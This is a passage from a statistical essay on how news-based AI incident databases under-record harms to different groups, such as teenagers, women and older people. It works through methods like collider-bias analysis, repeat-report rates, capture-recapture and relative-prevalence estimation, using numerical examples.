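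Both methods need many reports. When applicants with healthy finances complained most, raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the number of reports the betting test required from 638 to more than 16,000. If two groups are equally over-represented, the tests tend to identify the larger one first, so they can flag a small minority last. The AI Incident Database's six individual chatbot and self-harm cases from 2025 are far too few for tests like these.

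### Why the guarantee doesn't cover news-based datasets

Dai and colleagues say they are "actively excluding" accident catalogues from their framework, and they cite a paper by McGregor on the AI Incident Database as an example. Their method needs a reference population, which a catalogue of every kind of AI harm lacks. Richards and colleagues found that the largest category of victims was the public, and no company has a list of users that corresponds to the public.

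The method also treats each report as coming from one person who had a bad experience. But an entry in a news-based dataset may describe thousands of people, and the underlying report is usually by a journalist rather than a victim. The tests also assume that one report doesn't make the next more likely to come from the same group. Dai and colleagues say other statistical models could relax this assumption, but news coverage violates it badly, because a lawsuit over one teenager's death leads reporters to look for similar deaths.

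The editors' work can also affect which victims enter the dataset. While Atherton was searching the south-eastern European press in early 2026, a victim in the Balkans was more likely to be included than a victim of the same harm a few months earlier.

These problems remove the statistical guarantee, but dividing β by b still works as a rough check wherever a reference population exists. For the chatbot suicides, an analyst could use the estimate that teenagers are about 5% of the Americans under 50 who turn to AI for support. Suppose they account for exactly half of the high-profile cases. If their risk per user were the same as adults', a teenager's case would need to be 19 times as likely as an adult's to become high-profile. In the three-city shooting study, children were only about 1.2 times as likely as adults to make the news.

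It therefore seems that a real difference in risk could explain much of the gap, but this result depends on a doubtful figure for adult use. If the survey overstated the number of adult users fivefold, teenagers would be about 20% of users and the required reporting difference would fall from 19 times to four times. Journalists and lawyers could plausibly favor teenage cases by that much.

### Intersections

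Claims about intersections of identities need a different calculation. Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia's threefold figure for adolescent girls might reflect something about being both young and female that goes beyond being young or being female. The usual measure of such an association is the odds ratio, which here is the ratio of girls to boys among adolescent victims divided by the ratio of women to men among adult victims. It equals 1 if the balance of the sexes is the same in both age groups.

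In the dataset, each of the four numbers is a true number of harms multiplied by a reporting rate. Write s11 for the reporting rate for adolescent girls, s10 for adolescent boys, s01 for adult women and s00 for adult men. Multiplying through gives:

odds ratio in the data = true odds ratio × (s11 × s00) ÷ (s10 × s01)

Suppose each of the four groups suffers 1,000 harms, so that the true odds ratio is 1. The table compares two sets of reporting rates.

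| Group | Rate if only the combination gets extra coverage | Entries | Rate if youth and being female each get extra coverage | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescent girls | 0.3 | 300 | 0.3 | 300 |
| Adolescent boys | 0.1 | 100 | 0.15 | 150 |
| Adult women | 0.1 | 100 | 0.2 | 200 |
| Adult men | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Odds ratio | | 3 | | 1 |

Adolescent girls have 300 entries under both sets of rates, three times as many as adult men. If only adolescent girls get extra coverage, the data show a threefold association between being female and being adolescent that doesn't exist among the victims. If being female doubles a victim's chance of coverage at any age and being adolescent raises it by half for either sex, the data show no association, because the two effects multiply to give adolescent girls their rate of 0.3 (0.1 × 2 × 1.5). Coverage distorts the odds ratio only if the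 rate for adolescent girls is higher or lower than the two effects would produce together.

A simple count doesn't have this protection and would still mislead. With the second set of rates, adolescent girls make up 40% of the entries but only 25% of the victims. Adolescent girls could face special danger even if the true odds ratio were 1, because the ratio would be 1 if young people and women each faced a higher risk and girls faced the product of the two.

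Epidemiologists call this problem collider bias, the distortion that appears when two characteristics both affect who gets into a study. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023) give the general result in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*. If the logarithm of the probability of selection contains an interaction term δ between the two characteristics, the odds ratio among the selected cases is the true odds ratio multiplied by e^δ. In the table, δ is about 1.1 for the set of rates that produces the false association and zero for the harmless set.

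Gkatzionis and colleagues also show that risk ratios lack this protection. For example, if 600 of 1,000 female victims and 300 of 1,000 male victims were adolescents, the risk ratio would be 2 and the odds ratio 3.5. With the harmless set of rates, the dataset would contain 180 adolescent girls, 80 women, 45 boys and 70 men. The odds ratio would still be 3.5, but the risk ratio would fall to about 1.8. Researchers who report an intersection should therefore say which measure they used.

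Whether the advantages multiply or simply add is an empirical question about newsrooms. If an adult man has a 10% chance of coverage, and being adolescent adds 5 percentage points and being female adds 10, a girl's chance is 25% and the odds ratio in the data is 0.83 times the true one. The dataset would then understate the link between youth and being female, even though girls are the most likely to be covered. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) confirms that the direction of the bias depends on whether the combination's rate is above or below what multiplying the separate advantages would give.

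How large a reporting difference would explain Bogucka and colleagues' result depends on what "three times" means. If it is an odds ratio, a threefold reporting advantage for the combination of adolescent and female would be enough. But a dataset in which adolescent girls appear three times as often as their separate shares predict can have a far higher odds ratio. The hypothetical dataset described earlier has 180 adolescent girls instead of the expected 60, along with 20 boys, 120 women and 680 men, which gives an odds ratio of 51. No plausible preference among journalists covering the same kind of harm would produce that on its own.

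A threefold advantage is easier to imagine. Four steps between complaint and label would produce it if each favoured the combination by 32% more than the separate advantages of the two identities would predict. Labelling alone could contribute, because stories about fake nudes at schools so reliably state both identities. Studies of crime news are less useful here than they seem. Kaufman and colleagues measured the advantages of women and of children separately, and those separate advantages cancel out of an odds ratio. Sommers studied a combination, missing white women, but had no official count of them.

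Pooling different harms can also create an association even when journalists ignore identity. Suppose the press covers 3% of fake nudes and 1% of scams, whoever the victim is. If adolescent girls suffered only fake nudes and the other three groups only scams, harms to girls would be reported at three times the rate of harms to everyone else, and the odds ratio would triple. The harms that real groups suffer overlap more than this, but the remedy is still to calculate the odds ratio separately for each type of harm.

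An analyst also has to check that both identities belong to the same victim. Richards and colleagues found that incidents tagged both "vulnerable" and "user" often harmed other users as well as vulnerable ones. In one example, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex gave racist and violent replies. But in incidents tagged "vulnerable" and "public", one person commonly belonged to both categories, as a schoolchild does. A program that looks for two tags on one entry would treat these cases alike and count combinations of identities that no victim had.

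### Whether a stable bias cancels out of trends

When the reporting rate is unknown, comparing the same group at two dates can avoid the problem altogether, because a stable bias cancels out, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. The algebra is simple:

entries in year 2 ÷ entries in year 1 = (harms in year 2 ÷ harms in year 1) × (reporting rate in year 2 ÷ reporting rate in year 1)

If the reporting rate is the same in both years, the last fraction equals 1, however low the rate is. A database that records one teenage victim in 1,000 can correctly show that the number of teenage victims has doubled, but not that teenagers suffer more than adults.

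The rate wasn't stable in Mengesha and colleagues' case study. They estimate that harm per chatbot conversation about suicide or self-harm fell to about 0.55 times its earlier level between 2024 and 2025. An analyst who trusted the AI Incident Database would have divided a sixfold rise in entries by a threefold rise in conversations and concluded that harm per conversation had doubled. The error would have been larger with the OECD's monitor, where matching entries rose from 8 to 77.

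The researchers avoided this mistake by using the entries only as a lower limit and basing the trend on OpenAI's published figures. They are still uncertain about their result, and their model gives a weight of 59% to conversations increasing while the harm in each decreased, and 10% to both increasing.

News counts sometimes match other measures more closely. Entries on deepfake investment scams rose from 13 to 21 over the same two years, or 1.6 times, while complaints of investment fraud to the FBI's internet crime centre rose about 1.5 times. The complaints cover all investment fraud, so the agreement may be partly luck. Two counts of wrongful arrests after false face matches differ. The ACLU documented two cases in 2022 and two in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues' program found six matching entries in the AI Incident Database in each period, but estimated that they represented six people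 in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024. The researchers declined to name a trend.

We can assume a limit on how much the chance of a harm entering the database changed, rather than assume it stayed the same. TIME reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, or 2.25-fold overall. If the chance that a harm entered the database rose by at most half over that period, harms rose at least 1.5-fold. If that chance more than doubled, as the chatbot estimates suggest can happen in one year, harms may not have risen at all.

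Comparing two groups' trends also removes the bias from any increase in coverage that applies equally to both groups. Suppose entries about teenagers rise from 10 to 40 while entries about adults rise from 20 to 40. Entries about teenagers grew fourfold and entries about adults grew twofold, so the teenagers' growth is twice the adults'. If journalists became twice as likely to cover every AI harm, then harms to teenagers doubled and harms to adults stayed the same, which gives the same ratio. The calculation is an odds ratio with the year in place of one identity.

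Comparing growth rates between age groups fails if journalists become twice as likely to cover harms to teenagers but no more likely to cover harms to middle-aged users. If harms to both groups doubled, reports about teenagers would quadruple while reports about middle-aged users only doubled, and the difference would come entirely from press coverage. Attention to chatbots probably changed in this way, because the lawsuits that made them a major story were mostly about young people. To trust a faster rise in teenage victims, an analyst would need evidence that the likelihood of a middle-aged user's case being covered had risen as much over the same period.

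## Estimating reporting rates from repeat reports, overlapping lists and shared risk factors

Dai and colleagues' bound requires an analyst to assume a limit on how much any group over-reports. Other methods try to estimate reporting rates from the reports themselves, but they also need assumptions, just as Agostini and colleagues had to assume that neighbouring areas tend to flood together. Researchers in other fields have used repeat reports of the same incident, the overlap between separate lists, and risk factors that affect every group in the same way. AI incident databases violate the assumptions behind all three methods, often in ways that would make a poorly covered group seem to have few unreported victims.

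### Repeat reports of one incident

A damaged tree can stand in a street for weeks before anyone tells the city. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, estimate this delay from the reports that arrive after the first one. Their model assumes that residents report a problem at random moments but at a steady average rate until the city deals with it. The first report shows that the problem exists, and later ones show how often people report problems of that kind:

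reporting rate = repeat reports ÷ days observed after the first report

Both totals cover all incidents of the same type. The count excludes the first report because every incident in the data has one, so including it would make residents seem quicker to report than they are. The observation period also has to end for a reason that doesn't depend on future reports. If an analyst ended it just before each second report, she would count no repeats, however often people reported. Liu and colleagues ended it when the city inspected or worked on the tree, or after 100 days in their main analysis.

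The average delay before the first report is 1 divided by the rate. If an analyst also knows how long incidents last, the rate gives the share of them that get at least one report:

share reported = 1 − e^(−rate × duration)

Suppose two districts each have 100 blocked drains, and each drain stays blocked for ten days. An analyst sees only the first three rows of the table and calculates the rest from them.

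| | North district | South district |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 63 | 26 |
| Days observed after the first reports | 368 | 136 |
| Repeat reports | 37 | 4 |
| Estimated reports per day | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Share reported within ten days | 63% | 26% |
| Implied number of incidents | 100 | 100 |

The repeat reports show that North's raw count of blocked drains is 2.4 times South's only because its residents are more likely to report them. The estimate for South is uncertain because it depends on four repeats. If chance had produced two, the formula would give about 190 blocked drains, and six would give about 73.

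Liu and colleagues used 223,416 requests about street trees that New York residents made between mid-2017 and mid-2020. Residents reported hazards about 3.3 times as fast as illegal damage to trees, which suggests the method detects real differences in urgency. For one typical kind of hazard, the estimated reporting delay was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a low-risk problem with roots, sewers or pavements, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. In a comparison of smaller areas, similar incidents were reported about three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens.

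The differences by race were much smaller. When the white share of an area's population was one standard deviation higher, the reporting rate was 5.8% higher. The rate was about 4% lower for the same increase in the Black share and about 3% higher for the same increase in the Hispanic share. The Hispanic result differs from the flood and fraud studies, which found less reporting in Hispanic areas, so even the direction of a reporting gap may differ between problems. Areas with an older population reported slightly more slowly.

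The researchers also analysed more than 900,000 reports to Chicago's transport and water departments. People again reported urgent problems faster, and open fire hydrants fastest. Population density and the Black share of the population had effects in the same direction as in New York, but some other demographic factors did not.

In New York, areas with more recorded incidents per tree had, if anything, slightly lower reporting rates, so officials who took a high count as a sign of vigilant residents would have been wrong. Liu and colleagues also checked their estimates against storm damage, since they knew roughly when it had occurred.

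### Why extra news articles are not repeat reports

The method requires people to report independently. Liu and colleagues recommend it for public problems such as potholes, which strangers come across separately. They say it does not easily handle private problems such as bed bugs or food poisoning, where the people who might report are likely to talk to each other. New York's parks department gave the researchers anonymised caller details so they could remove repeat calls by the same person.

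In the AI Incident Database (AIID), by contrast, a single contributor often supplies many of an incident's articles. In the drain example, if one South resident filed two extra reports about each of the 26 known drains, the number of repeats would rise from 4 to 56 and the estimated rate to 0.41 a day. The formula would then imply that residents had reported 98% of the blocked drains and that South had only about 26 in total. The estimate would miss the other 74, although nobody had become more likely to report them. Similarly, if one contributor submitted many articles about each of a group's recorded cases, the group would seem to have almost no unrecorded victims.

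Removing articles by the same submitter wouldn't solve the problem, because the rate of coverage still wouldn't be steady. Lawsuits and new bills bring bursts of articles. The AIID's editors also leave out many of the repeat reports that the method needs, while the OECD's monitor (the AIM) sometimes counts a repeat report as a separate incident.

The method would be better suited to a deepfake advertisement that thousands of strangers see on a social media platform. Many of them might flag it separately, and the platform knows who flagged it, when they did, and when it took the advertisement down. It could compare reporting rates for advertisements aimed at older and younger users, but not for voice-cloning calls, which usually have a single witness.

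The AIID could also record every attempt to submit an incident it already holds, with a code for the submitter. These records might show how likely contributors are to submit a story about a teenager or a pensioner. They would measure only the collection step, so cases that no journalist covered would still be missing.

### Two lists and their overlap

Researchers can use two incomplete lists of the same events to estimate how many events both lists missed. *Two Wrongs Make a Right* (Cook, Blas et al., 2017) explains the idea with a fish pond. A single cast of a net shows only how many fish are in the net. But if a researcher marks those fish, releases them and casts again, the proportion of marked fish in the second catch estimates the proportion of the pond's fish that the first cast caught.

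This technique is called capture–recapture. Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle (2019), in *Capture-Recapture for Casualty Estimation and Beyond*, describe its use in counting people killed in wars, where destroyed institutions, danger to field workers and distrust leave only partial and unrepresentative lists. With two lists, the formula is:

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both

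Suppose that two databases record scams, and that an analyst counts the victims by age.

| | Older victims | Younger victims |
|---|---|---|
| Database A | 120 | 60 |
| Database B | 80 | 40 |
| In both | 40 | 10 |
| In at least one | 160 | 90 |
| Estimated total | 240 | 240 |

Half of the 80 older victims in database B are also in database A. If B's victims are typical, A contains about half of all older victims, so its 120 older victims imply a total of about 240. Only a quarter of B's younger victims are in A, so A's 60 younger victims also imply a total of about 240. Together, the databases contain 1.8 times as many older victims as younger ones, but the estimated totals are equal.

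Political scientists have applied this idea to news about conflict. In a 2015 article, Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan proposed using mark and recapture to estimate the true number of events, according to the Strauss Center's summary, *No News Is Good News*. Cook and colleagues developed a related method for databases that draw on several news agencies, such as Reuters and Agence France-Presse, and used it to study repression in Africa. In one of their simulations, two sources missed about 35% and 20% of events, for reasons related to the cause under study. The margin of error from a standard analysis of the combined reports never included the true effect.

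A study of police killings shows how well the method can work when one list comes from the news and the other doesn't. Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, compared US death records for 2015 with The Counted, a database that The Guardian built mainly from local news. They found 599 deaths only in The Counted, 36 classified as police killings only in the death records, and 487 in both. The formula gives an estimate of about 44 deaths missing from both lists, for a total of 1,166. The news-based list contained about 93% of that total, and the official records about 45%.

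The 93% is the share of officially recorded police killings that were also in the news list (487 of 523). Calculating this share for each race or age group would give the news list's reporting rate for that group, provided the officially recorded deaths were typical of the group. This would hold even if the official records missed some groups more often than others. Feldman and colleagues could not do this because they had no personal details for the 36 deaths missing from The Counted. They suspected that the news might have missed some rural deaths.

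### When the lists depend on each other

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, show that the estimated total is too low when two lists share sources, because they overlap more than independent lists would. Lists that were designed to cover different regions or political parties overlap less, so the estimate is too high.

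Lum and Ball re-examined a US government estimate of 7,427 police killings between 2003 and 2011, excluding 2010. The government's analysts had combined two lists of deaths, which they assumed were independent. But one list relied solely on public media to identify deaths in 26 states, and well-publicised deaths were probably also more likely to reach the other list, which the FBI compiled. Lum and Ball instead used estimates of dependence from homicide lists in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where between 68% and 93% of the pairs of lists overlapped more than independent lists would. If the US lists were similarly dependent, the total would be about 10,000, and the share of killings on neither list would rise from 28% to 47%.

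The correction multiplies the number of missed cases by an odds ratio, which is 1 for independent lists and higher for lists that tend to include the same cases:

missed cases = odds ratio × (only on A × only on B) ÷ on both

A total of 10,000 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.4. Feldman and colleagues tried a similar correction, with an odds ratio of about 2.5, but their total rose only from 1,166 to 1,233. Their news list was nearly complete, so even a large error in the number of missed cases had little effect on the total. AI incident datasets are probably far from complete, so dependence between lists would matter much more.

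Dependence between lists can bias a comparison between groups even if it is equally strong in both. In the scam example, an odds ratio of 3 would raise the number of missed older victims from 80 to 240 and the number of missed younger victims from 150 to 450. The totals would then be 400 and 540 instead of 240 each. The group with poorer coverage gets the larger correction, so an analyst who wrongly assumes independence will underestimate its share of the harm.

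Two databases can be statistically dependent even if they share no sources, because some cases are easier for everyone to find. Suppose that deepfakes harm 20 famous people and 180 private individuals. Two databases independently find 90% of the famous victims and 10% of the others, so each has 36 victims and they share 18. The formula gives a total of 72 instead of 200. Applying it separately to famous and private victims gives the correct 20 and 180. Cook and colleagues make a more general correction by letting each outlet's chance of covering an event depend on recorded characteristics, such as the distance to the outlet's office. Both methods can correct only for recorded characteristics.

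### What overlap between AI databases would measure

The three main AI incident datasets are poorly suited to this method because they all depend on the news, and probably on many of the same outlets. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many incidents all three have missed, although Allmendinger and colleagues showed that researchers can merge the datasets.

An estimate from the overlap between two news-based databases would mostly show how many harms the press had covered. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men suffer the same AI harm, and newspapers cover 100 of the women's cases and 40 of the men's. If each database finds a random half of the covered cases, their overlap would give estimates of about 100 cases for women and 40 for men, rather than 1,000 for each.

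| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Harms suffered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harms in the news | 100 | 40 |
| Database A | 50 | 20 |
| Database B | 50 | 20 |
| In both | 25 | 10 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 40 |

The method fully corrects for incidents the databases missed but does nothing about those that journalists missed, so the analyst would still conclude that women suffered 2.5 times as much harm as men, and might trust the result more because it had been corrected.

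Adding AIAAIC as a third list would not help. With three lists, cases can fall into seven visible combinations instead of three, which lets an analyst estimate how strongly the lists in each pair depend on each other. However, the standard model that Lum and Ball describe then has seven unknowns, which leaves no data to test it. The model also assumes there is no dependence that involves all three lists at once, and shared reliance on newspapers is that kind of dependence. If AIAAIC also found half of the covered cases, the estimates would still be 100 women and 40 men.

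Some harms have no chance of appearing on any of these lists. If hiring software unfairly rejects 300 older applicants who never learn why, their cases don't change the lists or their overlap, so the estimate would be the same if there were 3,000 of them. A group that mostly suffers such harms could have a small estimated total with a narrow margin of error.

Small numbers and inconsistent entries also cause problems. For chatbots and self-harm in 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found only six individual cases in the AIID and three in the AIM. The formula would give a total of six cases, meaning none were missed, if all three AIM cases were also in the AIID, but 18 if only one were. These are too few cases to split usefully by age or gender.

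An analyst also has to recognise when two entries describe the same incident, and Agarwal and Nene found that the AIID and AIAAIC structure their data differently. In the scam example, failing to match 10 of the 40 older victims who appear in both databases would raise the estimate from 240 to 320. Matching is easy when the entries describe a deepfake of a named senator, but harder when the victim is an unnamed schoolgirl or "an elderly woman". Poor matching would therefore exaggerate the number of missed cases among children and private individuals, while shared sources would understate it, and the two errors are unlikely to cancel exactly.

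### Using the sources inside one database

Some databases record who reported each event, so researchers can treat each type of source as a separate list. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) does this with the Missing Migrants Project, a database run by the UN's migration agency, by sorting its sources into international organisations, governments, charities and the media. The paper's model divides incidents into hidden types, each with its own typical death toll and chance of a report from each kind of source. This lets the model account for several kinds of source reporting the same large shipwreck.

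The database contained 1,562 deadly incidents from 2014 to 2025. Zens and Sigman estimated that between 2,200 and 2,591 had occurred, so the database had captured 60% to 71%. The chance of inclusion was about 60% for incidents with few deaths and 80% to 90% for larger ones. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, databases will miss a larger share of the cases in which a scammer or chatbot harms one person than of the cases in which a single system harms many people.

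The media supplied information on only 30% of the recorded incidents, compared with 72% for international organisations, so the database relied substantially on sources outside the news. Zens and Sigman still warn that its staff may not have recorded every source. For example, if a UN agency reported a shipwreck, staff might not have added a newspaper article about it. Changes in staffing and working methods also affected the results. The media were the strongest source in 2014 and 2015, and international organisations were the strongest later.

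A researcher could try the same approach with the court filings and academic papers in the AIID. But a contributor who has submitted a news article has little reason to look for a court filing as well, so a missing source would often mean that nobody had looked for it. The method would be more promising with lists compiled for other purposes. The compulsory federal reports could serve as a second list for robotaxi crashes, and a systematic search of court records could provide one for wrongful arrests. Court records would miss people who never sued, and lawsuits attract reporters, so an analyst would have to present results for several strengths of dependence between the lists, as Lum and Ball did.

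### Risk factors that work the same way in every group

Researchers can sometimes compare how much harm two groups suffered without knowing the amount for either group. *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) presents a way to do this for illnesses that doctors often fail to diagnose. The method estimates relative prevalence, which is the share of one group that has a condition divided by the share of another group that has it.

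Their method makes three assumptions. Every diagnosis is correct. Within a group, every patient who has the condition is equally likely to get a diagnosis, although the chance can differ between groups. Finally, patients with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition, whichever group they belong to. For AI harms, reports would take the place of diagnoses, and features such as how heavily someone uses a chatbot would take the place of symptoms. Under these assumptions:

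chance of a report = chance of harm given the person's features × group's reporting rate

Comparing people within one group cancels out the group's reporting rate and shows how much riskier one feature is than another. Each feature then gets a risk score, and the relative prevalence is one group's average score divided by the other's. The scores have no absolute scale, but this doesn't affect the ratio because any scaling factor would multiply both averages equally.

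Suppose a chatbot company has 1,000 teenage and 1,000 adult users, and only heavy use affects their risk of harm.

| Group | Use | People | Reports | Reports per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | Heavy | 600 | 15 | 25 |
| Teenagers | Light | 400 | 2 | 5 |
| Adults | Heavy | 200 | 10 | 50 |
| Adults | Light | 800 | 8 | 10 |

The teenagers have 17 reports and the adults 18. In both groups, heavy users have five times as many reports per person as light users. With a score of 5 for heavy use and 1 for light use, the teenagers average 3.4 and the adults 1.8, so the teenagers suffer 3.4 ÷ 1.8, or about 1.9, times as much harm despite having a similar number of reports. At the same level of use, teenagers have half as many reports as adults, so their reporting rate must be half as high.

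The totals remain unknown. The table would look the same whether 68 teenagers and 36 adults were harmed, with reporting rates of 25% and 50% respectively, or twice as many in each group were harmed and both rates were half as high.

### Partner violence in hospital records

Shanmugam and Pierson applied their method to intimate partner violence, which by one estimate doctors diagnose in only about a quarter of cases. They used US hospital records from 2008 to 2018 for women admitted through an emergency department, with 5,544 diagnosis codes as features. They estimated that partner violence was about twice as common among women recorded as legally unmarried as among other women. Their estimates were also higher for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, than for those on Medicare, which mainly covers older people. Ethnic minorities had higher estimated rates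 too.

Nobody knows the true figures for these patients, so the results can't confirm that the method worked, but they agree with earlier research. The method was also accurate in tests on real patient records with simulated illnesses. Some other methods gave estimates more than four times the true ratio in those tests. The results apply only to women who were ill or injured enough to stay in hospital.

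Shanmugam and Pierson suggest two checks. The first is whether a more flexible model, which allows symptoms to have different effects in each group, predicts diagnoses better. The second is whether the predicted share of diagnoses matches the actual share in every group. In the chatbot example, the first check would fail if heavy use multiplied reports by five among teenagers but by ten among adults. The hospital data passed both checks, but Shanmugam and Pierson acknowledge that no check can prove the assumptions, because the true cases cannot be observed.

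Like Dai and colleagues' method, this one needs data on people who were not harmed. The hospital had records for every patient, but the AIID can't show how common heavy use is among teenagers who used a chatbot safely. A company could supply this data from its logs and combine it with complaints from its users.

Even with those data, the second assumption would probably fail, because journalists prefer serious cases and victims of serious harm have more reason to complain. In the chatbot example, if heavy users' harms were more serious and twice as likely to produce a report in both groups, the score for heavy use would be 10 instead of 5, and the estimated ratio would rise from 1.9 to 2.3. The checks would not detect this, because heavy use would still have the same effect on reports in each group. Some allegations in the news also turn out to be false, which breaks the first assumption.

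### When identity is the cause of the harm

The third assumption rules out discrimination from the start. Suppose a company uses software to screen job applicants, and the men and women who apply have the same range of qualifications. The software wrongly rejects 10% of suitable men and 20% of suitable women, and wrongly rejected men and women are equally likely to complain. Women therefore make twice as many complaints. Because the method assumes that equal qualifications mean an equal risk of wrongful rejection, its estimate of relative prevalence will be 1 however badly the software treats women, and in this example it will wrongly estimate that women are twice as likely to complain.

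The checks don't help here either. If the software doubles the risk for women at every level of qualification, the complaints would follow the same pattern as if women faced the same risk as men but complained twice as often. Only uneven discrimination, such as against women with career breaks but not other women, might show up as a poor fit.

Shanmugam and Pierson argue that the estimate is still useful as a lower bound on the true ratio when the more affected group also has a higher risk at the same symptoms. For instance, the same injuries may be more likely to result from partner violence in a woman than in a man. In the hiring example, the bound is valid but gives little information, since the estimate is 1 and the true ratio is 2.

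The method doesn't always correctly identify the more affected group, although they also say that it will. Suppose the women are better qualified, so that their average risk score is 1.8 and the men's is 3.4, and the software triples the risk for women at every level of qualification. Women would then suffer about 1.6 times as many wrongful rejections per applicant as men, but the method would estimate about 0.53 times as many. That estimate is still a correct lower bound, but it wrongly identifies men as the more affected group.

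The same problem affects several well-known AI harms. A face recognition system that misidentifies people from some ethnic groups more often puts them at greater risk than other people whose photographs are equally clear. Classmates who make fake nudes may choose girls because they are girls, so a boy with as many photographs online would not face the same risk. The assumption is more plausible for harms in which identity mainly affects how people encounter a system. Call records could explain why older people lose more money to voice cloning if the only reason is that they answer more calls from unknown numbers, but not if scammers' scripts also work better on them than on younger people who answer as many calls.

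Shanmugam and Pierson's second application, to about 448,000 comments on news websites, raises a similar doubt. They estimated that comments referring to transgender, Black, Muslim or homosexual people were the most likely to be toxic, after allowing for annotators' failure to label some toxic comments. The method assumes that similar text is equally likely to be toxic whichever group it refers to, but a phrase that is harmless when used about one group can insult another.

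For discrimination, a direct test of the system can replace the assumption. Researchers could submit matched job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and measure how often the software wrongly rejects each version. If women's risk is three times as high at every level of qualification, the analyst can multiply the estimate of 0.53 by three to recover the true ratio of about 1.6. The remaining difference in complaints per wrongful rejection would be a difference in reporting. This method requires access to the software the employer used and data on everyone who applied, which a collection of news stories doesn't provide.
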